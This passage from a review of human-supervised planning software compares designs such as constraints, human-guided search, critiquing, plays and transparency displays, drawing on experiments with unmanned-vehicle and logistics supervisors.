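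A timer is also a crude filter. A supervisor who sets it to six minutes avoids many trivial alerts but may learn of an urgent change up to six minutes late. An alert based on the size of the improvement avoids this delay, but noise in the planner's estimates will set it off unless the planner has some protection against churn.

### Constraints and "what if" queries

A supervisor can also state something the plan must do, and the planner then returns the best plan that does it. This can make up for a missing factor, such as a strait that has just closed to traffic, provided the planner can represent it. The supervisor can also use this method to set minimum requirements that no set of weights captures.

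A hard constraint rules out every plan that breaks it. After a supervisor has entered several, there may be no plan left, and someone has to find out which constraint is responsible. *Interactive Human-Guided Optimization for Logistics Planning* describes a framework by Kopfer and Schönberger in which a person guides a vehicle-routing program by switching constraints on and off. With ten constraints, switching off each one in turn takes ten attempts. If no single change helps, there are 45 pairs to try, so the software should do the search.

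A soft constraint lets the planner depart from the request at a price. The aircraft-carrier planner that Ryan and colleagues designed treats a supervisor's suggested schedule in this way. In simplified form, it minimises

cost of the schedule + λ · (minutes of departure from the supervisor's request)

Suppose a supervisor asks to delay one aircraft by ten minutes, and the delay would add 15 to the cost of the schedule. If λ (lambda) is 1, ignoring the request adds 10, so the planner ignores it. If λ is 2, ignoring the request adds 20, so the planner delays the aircraft.

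The supervisor makes the request by dragging the aircraft's timeline earlier or later, and can also mark particular aircraft as priorities. The planner's new schedule appears as a second timeline below the current one, and a diamond-shaped chart shows whether it is better or worse for aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles. When Ryan and colleagues described the design in 2011, the display did not yet flag requests the planner had failed to meet, though the team was working on this. Without such a warning, a busy supervisor could easily assume the planner had followed the request.

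The tests against the experts' rules compared complete methods, so they do not show how much the soft constraints contributed.

A "what if" query lets the supervisor test a request before committing to it, but makes the review longer. The OPS-USERS experiments provide little evidence on whether queries are worth the extra time, because the comparison with an obedient supervisor did not separate the effect of queries from the effect of search areas.

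### Guiding the search

A planner can run out of time before it finds a good plan. In human-guided search, a person looks at the current plan, points the computer to the part that seems worth improving and freezes the rest. The computer returns the best improvement it finds there. A van can visit eight stops in 40,320 orders, but freezing the order of the first four leaves only 24.

In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (2001), Scott, Lesh and Klau tested how well people do different parts of this work. Their program planned routes for trucks delivering to 100 customers, each with a limited time window. The three participants had each used it for at least eight hours and worked at a table with the map projected onto it.

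In the first test, participants set each customer's "mobility" to high, medium or low. The computer could move only high-mobility customers, and only to routes that had no low-mobility customers. These guided searches improved 63% of the schedules, compared with 50% for unguided searches. All three participants were ahead of the unguided search for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but only one was still ahead after two minutes.

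Next, the three participants tried to pick out the customers whose reassignment could improve the schedule. About 11% of all customers qualified, compared with 16%, 19% and 9% of the customers each participant picked, so one participant did slightly worse than chance. The participants found the task very frustrating.

They were much better at deciding when to stop an unguided search. They let it run for just under a minute on average and got between 74% and 81% of the improvement available in two minutes. Stopping every search at 60 seconds would have got 68%.

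*Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) reviews experiments in which guidance had a larger effect. The computer used tabu search, a stronger method that temporarily forbids it to undo recent changes, so it doesn't keep returning to the same plans. Four people trained for two to four hours and then guided the search for ten minutes per problem. Without guidance, the computer took an average of 61 minutes to match their results on a delivery problem and 79 minutes on a problem of untangling the lines in a diagram.

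The results behind these averages are mixed. On the delivery problem, ten minutes of guided search beat ten minutes of unguided search in 16 of 20 cases, but beat 30 minutes of unguided search in only ten. After two and a half hours, the unguided search was ahead in 16 cases.

Faster computers also weaken the argument for human guidance. A machine 100 times faster would finish 61 minutes of unguided search in 37 seconds, but a person would need as long as before to study the map. People may keep an advantage when they know something that the computer's scoring formula leaves out. The experiments could not measure this, because the researchers used the same formula to score each plan.

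Guiding a search demands steady concentration. Scott and colleagues also had two novices guide about 40 searches each over two days. One of them got worse towards the end of each day and said he was tired. A supervisor who also has to identify targets could hardly work like this for a whole mission. Drawing a search area in OPS-USERS is less demanding because it takes a few seconds, and it can send a vehicle beyond the planner's short horizon.

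### Offering the best plan of each kind

Someone who sees only one recommendation can't tell what the alternatives were. The five plans with the highest scores are often nearly identical, so listing them may not help. If the five fastest routes all pass through the same gap between two storms, they will all fail when the gap closes. A more useful list would contain the fastest route through the gap, the fastest to the west of the storms and the fastest to the east.

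An ordinary planner can produce such a list:

1. It finds the plan with the highest score.
2. It adds a constraint that the next plan must differ in some important way, for example by passing the storms on another side or changing at least half of the task assignments.
3. It solves the problem again, and repeats the process until there are enough plans.

The person chooses among the plans and can take into account factors that aren't in the planner's model. The list can also include a compromise that no set of weights would select. Scott and colleagues mention an existing scheduling system that works similarly, offering solutions that are each best by a different criterion.

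But all the plans on the list still depend on the same forecast, which is why several pilots in the flight-planning experiment chose the worse route even after comparing routes. A display could reduce this problem by showing how each plan would turn out if the forecast were wrong. In the storm-route example, it would list 60 or 110 minutes for the route through the gap and 70 minutes for the route around it. Designers would still have to decide which forecast errors to show.

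More plans also take longer to review. In the earlier illustration, other tasks filled 35% of the supervisor's time and each plan took 12 seconds to review. Reviewing three plans every two minutes would raise utilisation from 45% to 65%. Reviewing three every 45 seconds would give the supervisor more work than they could finish in the time available.

The closest experiment is in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). The software offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan for every mission. Every participant saw both, so the experiment does not show whether two plans led to better decisions than one.

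### Having the software criticise the person's plan

With a critiquing system, the person makes the plan and the software checks it for problems. In the flight-planning experiment, such a system could have warned pilots about the headwinds some of them overlooked, without showing them a ready-made route before they had studied the weather.

A critic needs less knowledge than a planner. To warn about headwinds, it needs only the wind forecast and the pilot's route, whereas a planner has to weigh everything that makes one route better than another. If the model leaves out ice, a planner may recommend an icy route, but a critic will only fail to warn about one. The omission can still cause harm if the pilot takes the lack of a warning to mean that the route is safe.

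In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested a critic with medical technologists who were identifying antibodies. One group used the critic and the other worked without decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often.

The experiment is good evidence that a critic can catch mistakes, though it did not compare the critic with software that recommends an answer. The result may also not carry over from antibody cases, which have a correct answer, to vehicle planning, where two good supervisors may disagree about a route. A critic that treated every unusual preference as a mistake would soon annoy supervisors.

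Even an accurate critic can produce many false alarms if most plans are sound. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious fault, and the critic flags 90% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 plans, it flags nine faulty plans and nine sound ones, so half of its warnings are false.

The main drawback is that the person has to do the planning. This suits a pilot choosing one route, but a supervisor in OPS-USERS could not schedule four vehicles by hand fast enough. The software could still check the parts of a plan that the supervisor changes.

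### Calling plays

Delegation by plays reduces how much detailed planning the supervisor has to do. A play is a predefined pattern of tasks, like a set move that a sports team practises. Miller and colleagues described one such system, Playbook, in 2005. A supervisor might select "inspect building" and specify the building and a deadline. The software then chooses the vehicles, splits up the work and plans the routes. The supervisor can also fix some of these details, for example by insisting that the rotorcraft covers the roof.

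Plays are most useful when goals change, because one command can replace many requests. If an inspection takes three vehicles with four tasks each, the supervisor calls one play instead of arranging 12 tasks. But a play does not correct a wrong forecast, and the planner that fills in its details can still leave out something important.

A common objection is that plays can be brittle too. Designers write them for the situations they expect, just as they choose weights and constraints, so a fixed set may not fit a new situation. The usual reply is that supervisors can edit the plays. If the building's only landing site has flooded, the supervisor can change the play so that an aircraft circles instead of landing.

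Editing a play works for small changes, but someone has to notice that the play doesn't fit. Editing also takes the most time when the situation is least familiar, and the supervisor is probably already busy then. It also can't add an action that the vehicles or the software don't support.

Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version in 2005 with a game of capture-the-flag between teams of simulated robots. People performed better when they could use both plays and manual control, but they reported a slightly higher workload. In another of their experiments, flexible controls helped people supervise four robots but not eight. Both results fit the view that flexibility is useful as long as the supervisor has time to use it.

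### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Software can also display the information behind a plan, the reasons for choosing it and the predicted results. Researchers call this transparency. If the display shows that a route depends on a six o'clock weather forecast, a supervisor who has seen a newer forecast can reject the route without first working out a better one. Transparency is therefore most useful when the planner's information is out of date or incomplete and the supervisor has the missing information.

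Mercado and colleagues created this situation on purpose. Participants gave orders to unmanned vehicles, and software recommended the plans. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

Performance, trust and participants' usability ratings all rose with the level of transparency. Transparency did not increase workload or slow people's responses in this experiment, although earlier research had found that it did both.

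The high error rate gave participants a strong reason to check, since anyone who accepted every first recommendation would have been wrong in 37.5% of the missions. A planner that is wrong once in 100 missions gives its supervisor far less practice in spotting mistakes, and reading its explanations would rarely change the supervisor's decision. The experiment shows that people can use explanations to catch errors they half expect, but it provides weaker evidence that they would keep reading them for months.

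Uncertainty is harder to display well. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated another interface for managing unmanned vehicles. Showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, but people performed better when it was shown. As with adjustable weights, people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them.

Extra detail can also make supervisors more complacent. In one experiment, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that people were less complacent when they could see the software's reasoning, but that adding ambiguous information made them more complacent. A supervisor who can't interpret a detail may take it as a sign that the software has been thorough.

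A simple confidence rating may just make people more cautious in general. When researchers labelled automated advice as "somewhat" or "highly" confident, people's overall performance did not improve. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Unlike a rating of "somewhat confident", a note such as "Forecast is four hours old" gives a supervisor something specific to check.

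Newer research examines which part of a transparent display helps. *Deciphering automation transparency* criticizes earlier experiments for combining extra information with a recommendation, which could itself encourage automation bias. Its experiment separates the two in a task where people choose the best vehicle for a mission. If the information is enough on its own, designers could leave out the recommendation and let people decide for themselves.

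*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* adds feedback about trust. When a participant's trust is inappropriate, the software prompts them to slow down and check the display. This is possible in an experiment because the researchers know which advice is wrong. During a real mission, software that could detect its own bad plan could correct it instead. Feedback would be more realistic after the mission, once people know how the plan turned out.

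*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studies transparency together with handoffs of tasks between people and automation. Explanations could be especially valuable during a handoff, when a person has to regain an understanding of the situation quickly. But a long explanation would delay that person from acting.

### Comparing the designs

None of these experiments directly compared any two of the designs. They also used different tasks and measures, so the evidence ratings in the table are rough judgements.

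| Design | Main problem it addresses | Attention it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable prompts | Too many interruptions | Very little | Moderate for steadier workload; no overall gain in performance |
| Constraints and "what if" queries | Missing factors and changed goals that the supervisor can state | Some for each request | Weak, because experiments did not test them separately |
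| Human-guided search | A search that is too short or looks in the wrong place | High and continuous | Moderate for better scores, but from few people and older computers |
| Best plan of each kind | Missing factors and weights that do not match the supervisor's goals | Rises with each added plan | Weak, with no comparison against a single recommendation |
| Critiquing | Mistakes in the person's own plan | High, because the person does the planning | Good for antibody identification; indirect for vehicles |
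| Plays | Slow translation of new goals into tasks | Low for a standard play, higher for an edited one | Moderate with four simulated robots; no benefit from flexibility with eight |
| Reasons and uncertainty | Outdated information and missing factors that the supervisor knows about | Time to read the display, though one experiment found no added workload | Moderate for reasons; mixed for uncertainty and extra detail |
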